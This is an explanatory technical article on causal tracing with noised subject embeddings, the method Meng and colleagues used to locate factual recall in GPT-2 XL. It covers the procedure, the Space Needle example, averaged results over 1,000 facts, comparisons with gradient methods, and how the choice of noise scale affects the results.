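# Causal tracing with noised subject embeddings for locating factual recall in language models

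## What does a reader need to know about transformers and causal mediation?

Causal tracing is an experiment for finding which internal states of a language model matter when it completes a factual sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They add random noise to the model's input at the words that name the subject of a fact, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. They then restore chosen states from a run without noise to see which ones bring the correct answer back. In GPT-2 XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the results pointed to the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Understanding this finding and the later arguments about it requires some knowledge of how transformers work and of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method.

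### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model of this kind takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces a tokenizer cuts text into. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), for example, the name Pietro Mennea becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea.

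The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's position, so token number $i$ starts out as

$$h_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i).$$

A stack of layers then works on these vectors, 48 layers in GPT-2 XL. After each layer $l$ the model holds one vector per token, the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. Every layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between tokens, and the MLP module (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) processes each token separately. Each computes a vector, and the layer adds both vectors to the hidden state it received:

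$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the attention output. It draws on the previous layer's hidden states at this token and at all earlier ones:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The MLP output $m$ depends only on the token's own vector, once attention has added to it:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}^{(l)}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}^{(l)}\,\gamma(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

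The function $\gamma$ rescales the MLP's input, the matrix $W_{fc}$ expands it into a longer vector, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in that vector, and $W_{proj}$ brings the result back to the original length. Some models connect the attention and MLP modules differently. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, the two run in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the same layer's attention output.

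The model computes its prediction from the final token's hidden state after the last layer. Only attention moves information between tokens, so whatever the model computes at the words "Space Needle" can influence the next word only if attention carries it to the final token.

### A running sum and a single addition

Applying the update over and over gives

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big).$$

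A hidden state is therefore a running sum. After fifteen layers, it contains the original embedding plus thirty additions, fifteen from attention and fifteen from MLPs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that layers read from and add to, but that does no processing itself.

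A module output such as $m_i^{(15)}$ is only one of those thirty additions. Restoring a clean hidden state at layer 15 restores everything the model has added at that token up to that point, in any layer, while restoring a clean MLP output restores one addition and leaves the rest of the sum damaged. A strong effect from restoring the hidden state at layer 15 is therefore not evidence that layer 15 itself did anything special. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of several adjacent layers together.

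The sum is exact, but it is a poor guide to what an intervention will do. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, considers adding a vector to a hidden state midway through the model. Every later module takes the altered state as input and computes a different output through nonlinear functions, so the final state does not simply change by the added vector. A restored state can therefore have a large effect because of what later layers do with it.

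### Why the last token of the subject is special

GPT models read from left to right. In the attention formula above, token $i$ attends only to tokens 1 to $i$, because the model sets the attention weight on every later token to zero. The hidden states at the word "Space" are therefore identical whether the next word is "Needle" or "Shuttle". The last token of the name is the first that can attend to all of it. Later tokens can too, but Geva and colleagues single out the last subject token as the only position inside the name that attends to every part of it.

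To check what information the model adds at that token, they also used its hidden state to rank the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the share of top tokens found in those paragraphs rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the other positions they tried. The share was about 4% for the plain average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. Most of the increase came from early MLP modules.

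*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) shows in finer detail how a model combines fragments at a last token. It compares ordinary English words split in two that Llama 2-7B reassembles well, such as po + or ("poor"), with ones it reassembles badly, such as err + or ("error"). For pairs like this, which share their last piece, copying one early layer's attention output from the good case into the bad one closed 53% of the gap on average. For pairs that share their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed 1%, and copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The same pattern held in twelve models. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encodings, a newer scheme, and five to ten in models with learned position vectors, which GPT-2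 uses. The study tested single words, and a long name may well need more layers.

The last token of a name can gather the whole name but may not always store all of it. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector to make a model spell out a name from the hidden state of the name's last token alone. The best models got up to 65% of names exactly right, with "New York City" for "NYC" counted as a failure. The figure reached 93% when the model could also see the original sentence and so copy from it. The 65% is far above the 9% for arbitrary three-token sequences, so the state clearly holds something specific to names. Still, part of a name may remain only at its earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it later.

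### Facts as triples, and MLPs as memories

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*Space Needle*, *is located in*, *Seattle*). They prompt the model with the subject and relation ("The Space Needle is located in the city of") and measure the probability it gives to the object as the next token. If the object is several tokens long, they measure only the probability of the first.

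Most of the prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased facts, with subjects and objects found in WikiData, a knowledge base. Each record contains a true fact, a false object for testing edits to a model, rewordings, and prompts about similar subjects. Causal tracing needs only the true facts that a model already completes correctly.

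MLP modules were a plausible place to look for such facts before anyone traced them. They hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed a way to read them. Leaving out the bias term, an MLP's output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i ,$$

where each key $k_i$ comes from the module's first matrix, each value $v_i$ from its second, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. An input that matches a key strongly gives the corresponding value a large weight in the sum.

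Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each one most. Graduate students who read the prefixes found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as text about television shows. The results for the values were weaker. In the top layers, a value's highest-ranked next token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers the match was close to zero.

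A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. The output is therefore a blend, and these results don't show that one key and its value store a fact such as "Space Needle, Seattle". The larger claim, that these pairs store knowledge as well as patterns, came from Dai and colleagues in 2022, who coined the term "knowledge neuron". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) gives a sceptical history of this idea. The memory view has lasted in later work: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites the intervening probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where models store facts. Busigin and Pinter disagree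 with one part of this view. When they scaled an early MLP's output up and down, the quality of the reassembled word changed smoothly, with no threshold. They conclude that the MLP does not look up a discrete entry, at least when it joins word pieces.

### Causal mediation analysis

Knowing what activates a neuron is not enough to establish whether the model relies on it when it answers. That requires an intervention, and causal mediation analysis provides a way to separate the intervention's effects by the route they take. The definitions used here come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, illustrates them with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, a step on one of the routes from cause to outcome.

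Some invented numbers help. Suppose 70 patients in 100 recover with the drug and 40 without it. The total effect is 30 points. Now withhold the drug, but give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on it, and suppose 50 recover. The indirect effect, the part that runs through aspirin, is 10 points. In symbols, with $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Y$ for recovery and $Z_x$ for the aspirin a patient would take under treatment,

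$$\mathrm{TE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

The direct effect is the change in outcome from giving the drug while holding aspirin at the level each patient would have taken without it. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, but they need not in nonlinear ones. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at its untreated level. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. Transformers are nonlinear, so the effects of their separate parts need not sum to the total effect. Pearl also defined effects that pass through chosen paths only, and causal tracing uses this idea when it severs a module.

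The indirect effect is hard to measure in patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Experimenters can avoid this problem with a neural network by running it repeatedly on the same sentence and setting any internal value they choose.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced the method to language models to study gender bias. Researchers had already been forcing neurons on or off for a few years, but without dividing up effects this way, according to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024). In a worked example with the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" moves the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect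 is the proportional change in that ratio, roughly 92.6. To find the indirect effect of one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and measured how far the ratio moved.

They did the same with attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The strongest heads were in the middle layers, whereas the most influential neurons were in the embeddings and the first layer. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

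Meng and colleagues kept that study's scheme but changed the mediator, testing whole hidden states and module outputs instead of neurons or heads. These units are coarse, and Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can learn that a layer's state matters without learning much about how the information inside it is encoded. But there are few enough units to test every one, since a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has 480 hidden states after the embeddings. In the drug example, the noised subject corresponds to the untreated patient, a single clean hidden state to the aspirin, and the probability of "Seattle" to recovery.

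## How does the corrupt-and-restore experiment work, and what did it find in GPT-2 XL?

Causal tracing compares a clean run of the model, a corrupted run with noise added to the subject embeddings, and hundreds of restored runs, each of which keeps the noise but restores a different hidden state from the clean run. The experimenter records the probability of the correct object in every run.

### The procedure step by step

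Suppose the prompt has $T$ tokens, the subject occupies tokens $p$ to $q$, and $o$ is the first token of the correct object. Meng and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Run the model on the intact prompt (the clean run). Save the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ and the module outputs $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ for every token $i$ and layer $l$, and record the probability $P[o]$.
2. For each subject token, draw a vector $\epsilon_i$ of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, and replace the embedding $h_i^{(0)}$ with $h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon_i$. Run all the layers on this damaged input (the corrupted run) and record $P_*[o]$.
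3. Start again from the same damaged input and choose one token $i$ and one layer $l$. When the computation reaches that point, overwrite the hidden state with the clean vector from step 1, then let the remaining layers run without further interference (a restored run). Record $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other token and layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, and average.

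Two subtractions turn these probabilities into effects:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct object. The indirect effect is how much restoring one clean state raises that probability again. It is zero if restoring the state changes nothing, equal to the total effect if the probability returns to its original value, and negative if the correct object becomes even less likely. Meng and colleagues left out the direct effect, the part that bypasses the chosen state, because they found it noisy and uninformative.

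The same procedure works for modules if the experimenter overwrites either MLP outputs or attention outputs in step 3, instead of a hidden state. Overwriting a single output has very little effect, so Meng and colleagues overwrite ten at a time, at layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ of the same token, and plot the result at layer $l$. The window is shorter near the bottom and top of the model.

In code, steps 2 and 3 must use the same noise, or the difference between their results will partly reflect two different random draws. The noise can be added before or after the position vectors, because GPT-2 simply adds those vectors to the embeddings. Meng and colleagues number the layers from 0, so their layer 15 is the sixteenth of 48, about a third of the way up.

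### What a restored state can repair

Suppose step 3 overwrites the hidden state of the last token of "Space Needle" at layer 15 with its value from the clean run. The other subject tokens are still noisy, and this token can attend to them from layer 16 onwards, so the noise may partly corrupt its state again. The words after the subject have already attended to a noisy subject for sixteen layers, and they can draw on the clean state only in the remaining 32.

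Some results follow from the architecture alone. The model computes its prediction from the last token's final hidden state, so restoring that state must bring back the full clean probability. Restoring any other token's final hidden state must do nothing, because no later layer uses it. Restoring the last token's embedding also does nothing, because it was never noisy. The indirect effect at the last token must therefore rise from zero at the embedding to the total effect at the final layer, and tracing can only show where that rise occurs.

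Restoring a subject token's state in the middle layers need not have a strong effect. A model could pass the separate pieces of a name forward and combine them only at the end of the prompt, in which case restoring any single state within a multi-token name would have little effect. One-token subjects are an exception, because restoring the only noisy embedding removes all of the corruption, and restoring that token's state after the first layer or two leaves little opportunity for damage.

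### The Space Needle prompt in numbers

Arora's (2023) tutorial notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)* reproduces the first trace that Meng and colleagues published, on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". GPT-2 XL's tokenizer splits this prompt into seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The subject is the first four tokens, including the article, and its last token is "le".

Arora runs the model on the intact prompt, then adds noise to the four subject tokens. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.135, three times that of the model's token embeddings, and a fixed random seed keeps it the same in every run. The most probable next tokens are:

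| Rank | Clean run | Corrupted run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Seattle, 97.6% | Los, 3.3% |
| 2 | Bellev, 0.28% | San, 3.2% |
| 3 | Portland, 0.22% | Seattle, 2.6% |
| 4 | comma, 0.15% | Toronto, 2.6% |
| 5 | Vancouver, 0.14% | Chicago, 2.5% |

The total effect is $0.976 - 0.026 = 0.950$, or 95 percentage points.

In the corrupted run, shown in the second column of probabilities, the top ten tokens are all North American cities or the first pieces of their names. The list continues with Houston, Atlanta, Austin, St and Denver, and the ten tokens together account for only about 24% of the probability. The noise removes the information about which landmark the sentence describes, but the words "is in downtown" are intact and still make a city the likely next word. Seattle is a large city, so it keeps a few percent. Causal tracing therefore measures how much of the subject's contribution is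 recovered, beyond what could be guessed from the rest of the sentence.

The method tracks the probability of the correct answer, not just the model's top answer, because a small change in probability can change which answer ranks first. In the corrupted run, Seattle is only 0.7 percentage points behind "Los". Restoring a state that raised Seattle by one point and left the other cities' probabilities unchanged would make the top answer correct again, but would recover only about 1% of the total effect. Restoring a state that brought Seattle back to 50% would have an indirect effect of 47 points, half of the total.

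For the restored runs, Arora restores single hidden states, MLP windows and attention windows in turn, each at seven tokens and 48 layers. That makes 1,008 runs, which Arora estimates take under a minute on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The notebook plots the resulting probabilities as three heatmaps. The model's architecture determines a few of the values in advance. Restoring "downtown" at the last layer gives 97.6%, an indirect effect of 95 points, and restoring "le" there gives 2.6%, an effect of zero.

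Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) run the same trace in about 20 lines of code, in a notebook that uses their *pyvene* library. Their heatmaps reproduce both clusters of strong effects that Meng and colleagues reported for this prompt, one at the end of the subject and one at the end of the sentence. This confirms that the procedure is easy to repeat, but the notebook tests the same model on the same sentence, with a single draw of noise. Its window runs from $l-5$ to $l+4$ rather than from $l-4$ to $l+5$, so the location of a windowed peak is uncertain by one layer when comparing results.

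For other sentences, the original code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, includes a notebook that readers can adapt to trace any statement.

### The experiment on 1,000 facts

A heatmap for one landmark could be unrepresentative, so Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. To find them, they let the model continue prompts from CounterFact, always taking its most probable next token. They kept a text if the continuation named the correct object before any other capitalized word. The prompt for tracing was all the text before the object, so it could include a few words the model had generated. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) gives the number of facts as 1,209, which may be the larger pool from which the 1,000 came.

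In the clean run, the model gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0%. The average can be this low because the selection rule only requires the object to be the most probable next token, and a token can rank first with a probability far below 50%. The 97.6% for the Space Needle fact is unusually high.

The experiment used ten corrupted runs per fact, each with different noise. Corruption lowered the mean probability of the correct object from about 27% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The choice of noise scale affects the results a good deal.

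They then restored states one at a time. Prompts differ in length, so they averaged by a token's role, such as last token of the subject or last token of the prompt, and not by its number in the sequence. The best results for each kind of restoration were:

| What they restored | Where | Mean probability | AIE | Share of total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 17.2% | 8.7 points | 47% |
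| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 10.1% | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 points | 43% |

Meng and colleagues report the first three AIE figures and the probabilities of 15.0% and 16.5%. The remaining entries are calculated from their numbers. Each share is one average divided by another, which is not the same as the average of each fact's normalized effect.

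The hidden states with strong effects fall into two clusters: an early site at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, and a late site at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. Meng and colleagues call the late site unsurprising, for the reason given above, and present the early site as the discovery. Their 95% confidence intervals show that the peaks at both sites exceed the effects elsewhere by more than chance variation among the 1,000 facts would explain.

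At the early site, MLP outputs had about four times the effect of attention outputs, while attention had the larger role at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the MLP modules retrieve knowledge about the subject at the early site, and attention at the late site brings it to the place where the model predicts the next word. They also reran the hidden-state trace with the MLP modules severed, and the results also indicated that MLP computation matters for the early site.

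### How to read the percentages

The table mixes two interventions. The figure of 8.7 points comes from overwriting one vector in one layer, while the figures for MLP and attention come from overwriting ten vectors in ten layers. Dividing 6.6 by 8.7 therefore doesn't show that MLP modules supply three-quarters of what the hidden state carries, and it means nothing that 6.6 and 1.6 nearly add up to 8.7. The hidden state is a running sum up to layer 15, whereas an MLP window around layer 17 covers additions from layers 13 to 22, some of which come later. Comparing MLP with attention at the same token is fairer because both use ten layers.

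Meng and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for the effect of restoring the best single hidden state, at around layer 15 of the last subject token. In the main text, its AIE is 8.7 points, which would raise the average score from the corrupted baseline of 8.47% to about 17.2%. In an appendix, they write that the score rises to 15.0%, which would make the AIE only 6.5 points. The same appendix also gives 15.0% for the best MLP window, where it matches the reported effect of 6.6 points up to rounding. Most likely, the MLP figure ended up in the sentence about hidden states by mistake. If 15.0% were correct for the hidden state, the early site's share of the total effect would fall from 47% to 35%, but the location of the peak would not change.

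Restoring the best state recovers only 47% of the lost probability, partly because the best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective hidden state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the mean probability reached 19.5% (59% of the way back). The best MLP window for each fact, at any token, raised it to 23.6% (81% of the way), and the best attention window raised it to 19.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, since the highest of several hundred noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck. The gap between 23.6% and 15.0% still suggests that the most effective place to restore varies between facts, and some facts do depart from the average pattern.

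Averaging raw probabilities also gives more weight to facts whose objects GPT-2 XL predicted with high probability, so the average map mostly reflects those facts. The Space Needle fact, with a total effect of 95 points, can move the average about five times as much as a typical fact. A fact whose object starts at 5% can contribute almost nothing, even if its trace clearly points to a single state.

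### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used these traces to propose a mechanism for factual recall. At the last token of the subject, the input to a middle-layer MLP module encodes who or what the subject is. Its output contains properties the module has learned about that subject. The outputs of several such modules add up in the hidden state, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

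The hypothesis places factual associations along three dimensions:

- in the MLP modules, as opposed to attention;
- in a range of middle layers;
- at the moment when the model processes the last token of the subject.

The third part implies that the MLP modules retrieve a set of properties at "le", perhaps including the city, rather than the answer to a particular question. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the hidden states at "le" would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the architect or the year of construction. Later computation must therefore select the relevant property. This fits the wording of the hypothesis, which refers to properties of the subject and not of the object. The hypothesis leaves the selection to the attention modules and the later tokens, about which it is much less specific.

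The traces support the three parts unequally. The evidence for the last subject token is the most direct, because the experiment tested every token and this one stood out. The evidence for the middle layers is fairly good, though both the hidden states and the ten-layer windows blur the exact location. The evidence that MLP modules store the facts is weaker. Restoring an MLP output brings back part of the answer, so the information passes through that output in the clean run. But an MLP module that only reformatted information from earlier layers for later layers to use would also produce a strong effect. Causal tracing changes the temporary activations of one run, not the weights, which persist between runs. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this gap and tried to close it with a second experiment, in which they edited the weights of a single MLP module.

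Meng and colleagues also conjectured that no layer in the middle range has a special role, and that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP modules. The choice of module might not matter much if they all add their outputs to the same running sum. Meng and colleagues were encouraged by a 2021 finding from Zhao and colleagues that swapping adjacent layers in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, barely changed its behaviour.

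This conjecture does not follow from the traces. If anything, the negligible effect of a single MLP output suggests that the model normally spreads a fact's retrieval over several layers. A single module might still be able to hold a whole fact, even if training did not put it there, but only an edit can test whether someone could write one into it. The analogy with BERT is also loose, because exchanging two neighbouring layers is a much smaller change than moving a fact from one end of the middle range to the other.

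### Comparison with integrated gradients

Causal tracing takes a lot of compute. At 480 hidden states per ten-token prompt, 1,000 such prompts with ten noise draws each would need 4.8 million restored runs, and the MLP and attention windows triple that number. Gradient methods need far less compute because a single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every internal value at once. Each gradient measures how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in that value.

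Meng and colleagues compared their traces with integrated gradients, a standard method from 2017. It does not take the gradient at one point only. It starts from a baseline value $h'$, moves in a straight line to the actual value $h$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h) = (h - h') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_h\, P[o]\big(h' + \alpha (h - h')\big)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. They approximated the integral with 50 steps, did this for each hidden state, MLP output and attention output, and plotted the length of the resulting vector. The heatmaps were scattered. Neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP modules stood out, and Meng and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients are very sensitive to local features but miss the larger pattern.

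The comparison is limited to heatmaps for five prompts (three about people, one about a company and one about a brand), with no average over many facts. Plotting a vector's length also discards its sign, so a state that pushes towards the right answer looks the same as one that pushes away from it. Still, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers widely regard replacing activations as a more rigorous test of a component's role than integrated gradients, since it measures the effect of changing the component.

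A different gradient method did find the pattern. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) multiplied each layer's activations in GPT-2 XL by their gradients. They took the gradient of the correct object's probability compared with that of a wrong one, such as Paris against Rome for the Eiffel Tower. Averaged over 1,000 CounterFact statements, their map closely matched the one from causal tracing, including the early site at the last subject token. The scattered heatmaps were therefore probably due to the particular gradient method used, or to looking at prompts one by one, rather than to gradients in general. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass per statement, and it doesn't corrupt the subject with noise, so the match is also modest independent support for the early site.

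Gradients can even estimate the indirect effect itself. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the corrupted run as if it responded in a straight line to small changes in its activations. In the notation used here, with $h_*$ for the noisy value of a state and $h$ for its clean value,

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) \approx \nabla_{h} P_*[o] \cdot (h - h_*).$$

The clean run supplies $h$, the corrupted run supplies $h_*$, and one backward pass through the corrupted run supplies the gradient for every state. These three passes replace the 480 restored runs needed for a ten-token prompt. However, the estimate is linear, and it can be far off for the states that matter most, because replacing a whole noisy hidden state with a clean one is not a small change and the layers above it are nonlinear. Sarti and colleagues likewise describe their own method as a quick approximation that lacks the causal guarantees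 of an actual intervention.

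## How much noise is needed, and how does its scale affect the result?

If the noise is too weak, the model can still answer correctly, so restoring a state has almost no effect. Noise that is too strong gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Meng and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the model's token embeddings, which they estimated over a body of text. Many later studies keep the factor of three but measure the embeddings' standard deviation differently.

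Meng and colleagues write the noise as $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0;\nu)$. The second parameter in this notation is usually the variance, but here $\nu$ is the standard deviation, since they set $\nu = 3\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the embeddings. Arora's 0.135 for GPT-2 XL is also a standard deviation, which puts that of the embeddings at about 0.045. Treating 0.135 as a variance would give noise with a standard deviation of 0.367, more than eight times that of the embeddings. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid the ambiguity by writing $\mathcal{N}(0,\nu^2)$.

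### What three standard deviations does to an embedding

Let $e$ be an embedding of $H$ numbers (1,600 in GPT-2 XL) with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the numbers average about zero, the squared length of $e$ is about $H\sigma^2$. The noise $\epsilon$ consists of $H$ independent numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $k\sigma$, so its squared length is about $k^2 H \sigma^2$. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector, which makes $e \cdot \epsilon$ close to zero. The cosine of the angle between the original and the noised embedding is then

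$$\cos(e,\, e+\epsilon) = \frac{\|e\|^2 + e\cdot\epsilon}{\|e\|\,\|e+\epsilon\|} \approx \frac{\|e\|}{\sqrt{\|e\|^2 + \|\epsilon\|^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

| Noise scale $k$ | Cosine | Angle | Original embedding's share of squared length | Length compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63° | 20% | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 0.32 | 72° | 10% | 3.2 times |
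| 4 | 0.24 | 76° | 6% | 4.1 times |

With 1,600 dimensions, the cosine at $k=3$ varies by about 0.02 between noise draws. It varies more between tokens because their embeddings differ in length. An embedding one and a half times the typical length has a cosine of 0.45 under the same noise.

The cosine matters more than the length because of layer normalization, the function $\gamma$ in the MLP formula. GPT-2 also applies this function before each attention module. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the result stays the same. The first attention module therefore receives a noised embedding at the usual size, but only a tenth of its squared length comes from the original word.

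Length still affects the result indirectly. The hidden state is a running sum that starts out three times too long, so the ordinary-sized vectors that the early layers add change its direction less than they would in a clean run.

Noise at this scale leaves information about the subject in the embedding. Along the direction of $e$, the noise has a standard deviation of $3\sigma$, while $e$ has a length of about $40\sigma$. A program that compared the noised vector with every embedding in the vocabulary could probably still identify most tokens. The corruption works because the model never had to learn to filter out such noise.

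### Other kinds of noise in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the exact form of the corruption. With noise of one standard deviation, the average total effect was very small, and the indirect effects were hard to detect.

They also tried uniform noise, with each number drawn evenly from the range $-3\sigma$ to $3\sigma$. This produced total effects large enough for tracing, but smaller than those of the Gaussian noise. A uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of $3\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or about $1.7\sigma$, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The uniform noise was therefore weaker than the Gaussian noise as well as different in shape, and its lower strength may explain the smaller effects.

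A third kind of noise was drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings. Its overall variance is the same as that of the noise at one standard deviation, but it too produced total effects large enough for tracing, though again smaller than the standard rule's. The formula above does not cover this case because the noise has a nonzero mean. Much of the difference is probably due to direction, since the standard noise spreads evenly over all 1,600 dimensions, while the matched noise falls mostly along the directions in which real embeddings differ from one another. The model is likely to be most sensitive to those directions.

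In the standard experiment, the last subject token is also the last noised token, so the early site might only mark the boundary between noised and intact tokens. As a final check, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat, which they attribute to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation, but the strong effects stayed at the last subject token, and the MLP effect there remained pronounced. This is better evidence for the early site than the tests that changed the noise distribution, because a boundary effect should have moved one token to the right. All four corruptions still give the model vectors that match no real word, a problem that swapping in another subject avoids.

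### One rule, several values

How much noise "three standard deviations" adds depends on which embeddings are measured. Meng and colleagues sampled running text, where common tokens count many times. Park and Jo use only the tokens of the subjects, so pieces of names dominate. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses the embedding matrix, in which every vocabulary entry counts once. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes the original rule in yet another way, as noise proportional to the standard deviation over all input embeddings.

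These choices may not matter much. If an estimate of $\sigma$ is 20% too high or too low, the true $k$ is 3.6 or 2.4 instead of 3, and the cosine is 0.27 or 0.38. The values that studies have actually used differ by far more than that:

| Source | Model | Standard deviation of the noise | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues, early version | GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | Fixed value |
| Arora | GPT-2 XL | 0.135 | Three times that of the embeddings |
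| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | 0.025 | Size of the model's embeddings |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-NeoX | 0.03 | Size of the model's embeddings |

The early version's noise level of 0.1 is only 2.2 standard deviations by Arora's figure for the embeddings. That version reports a mean probability of 8.47% for the correct object after corruption, and the final version's total effect is based on the same figure. The published averages for GPT-2 XL may therefore come from noise somewhat weaker than the three-standard-deviation rule implies, unless the original estimate of $\sigma_t$ was lower than Arora's.

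The discrepancy is larger for GPT-J. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 0.094 and cited Meng and colleagues for the procedure, but they report 0.025. The two values differ by a factor of almost four, so they cannot both be three times the same standard deviation. If 0.094 is three standard deviations, then 0.025 is only 0.8, which is weaker than the noise that was too weak in GPT-2 XL. If 0.025 is three, then 0.094 is about eleven, which gives a cosine of 0.09. Measuring GPT-J's embeddings would show which value fits the rule. Raw effects from the two studies are not comparable. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so their noise was not too weak.

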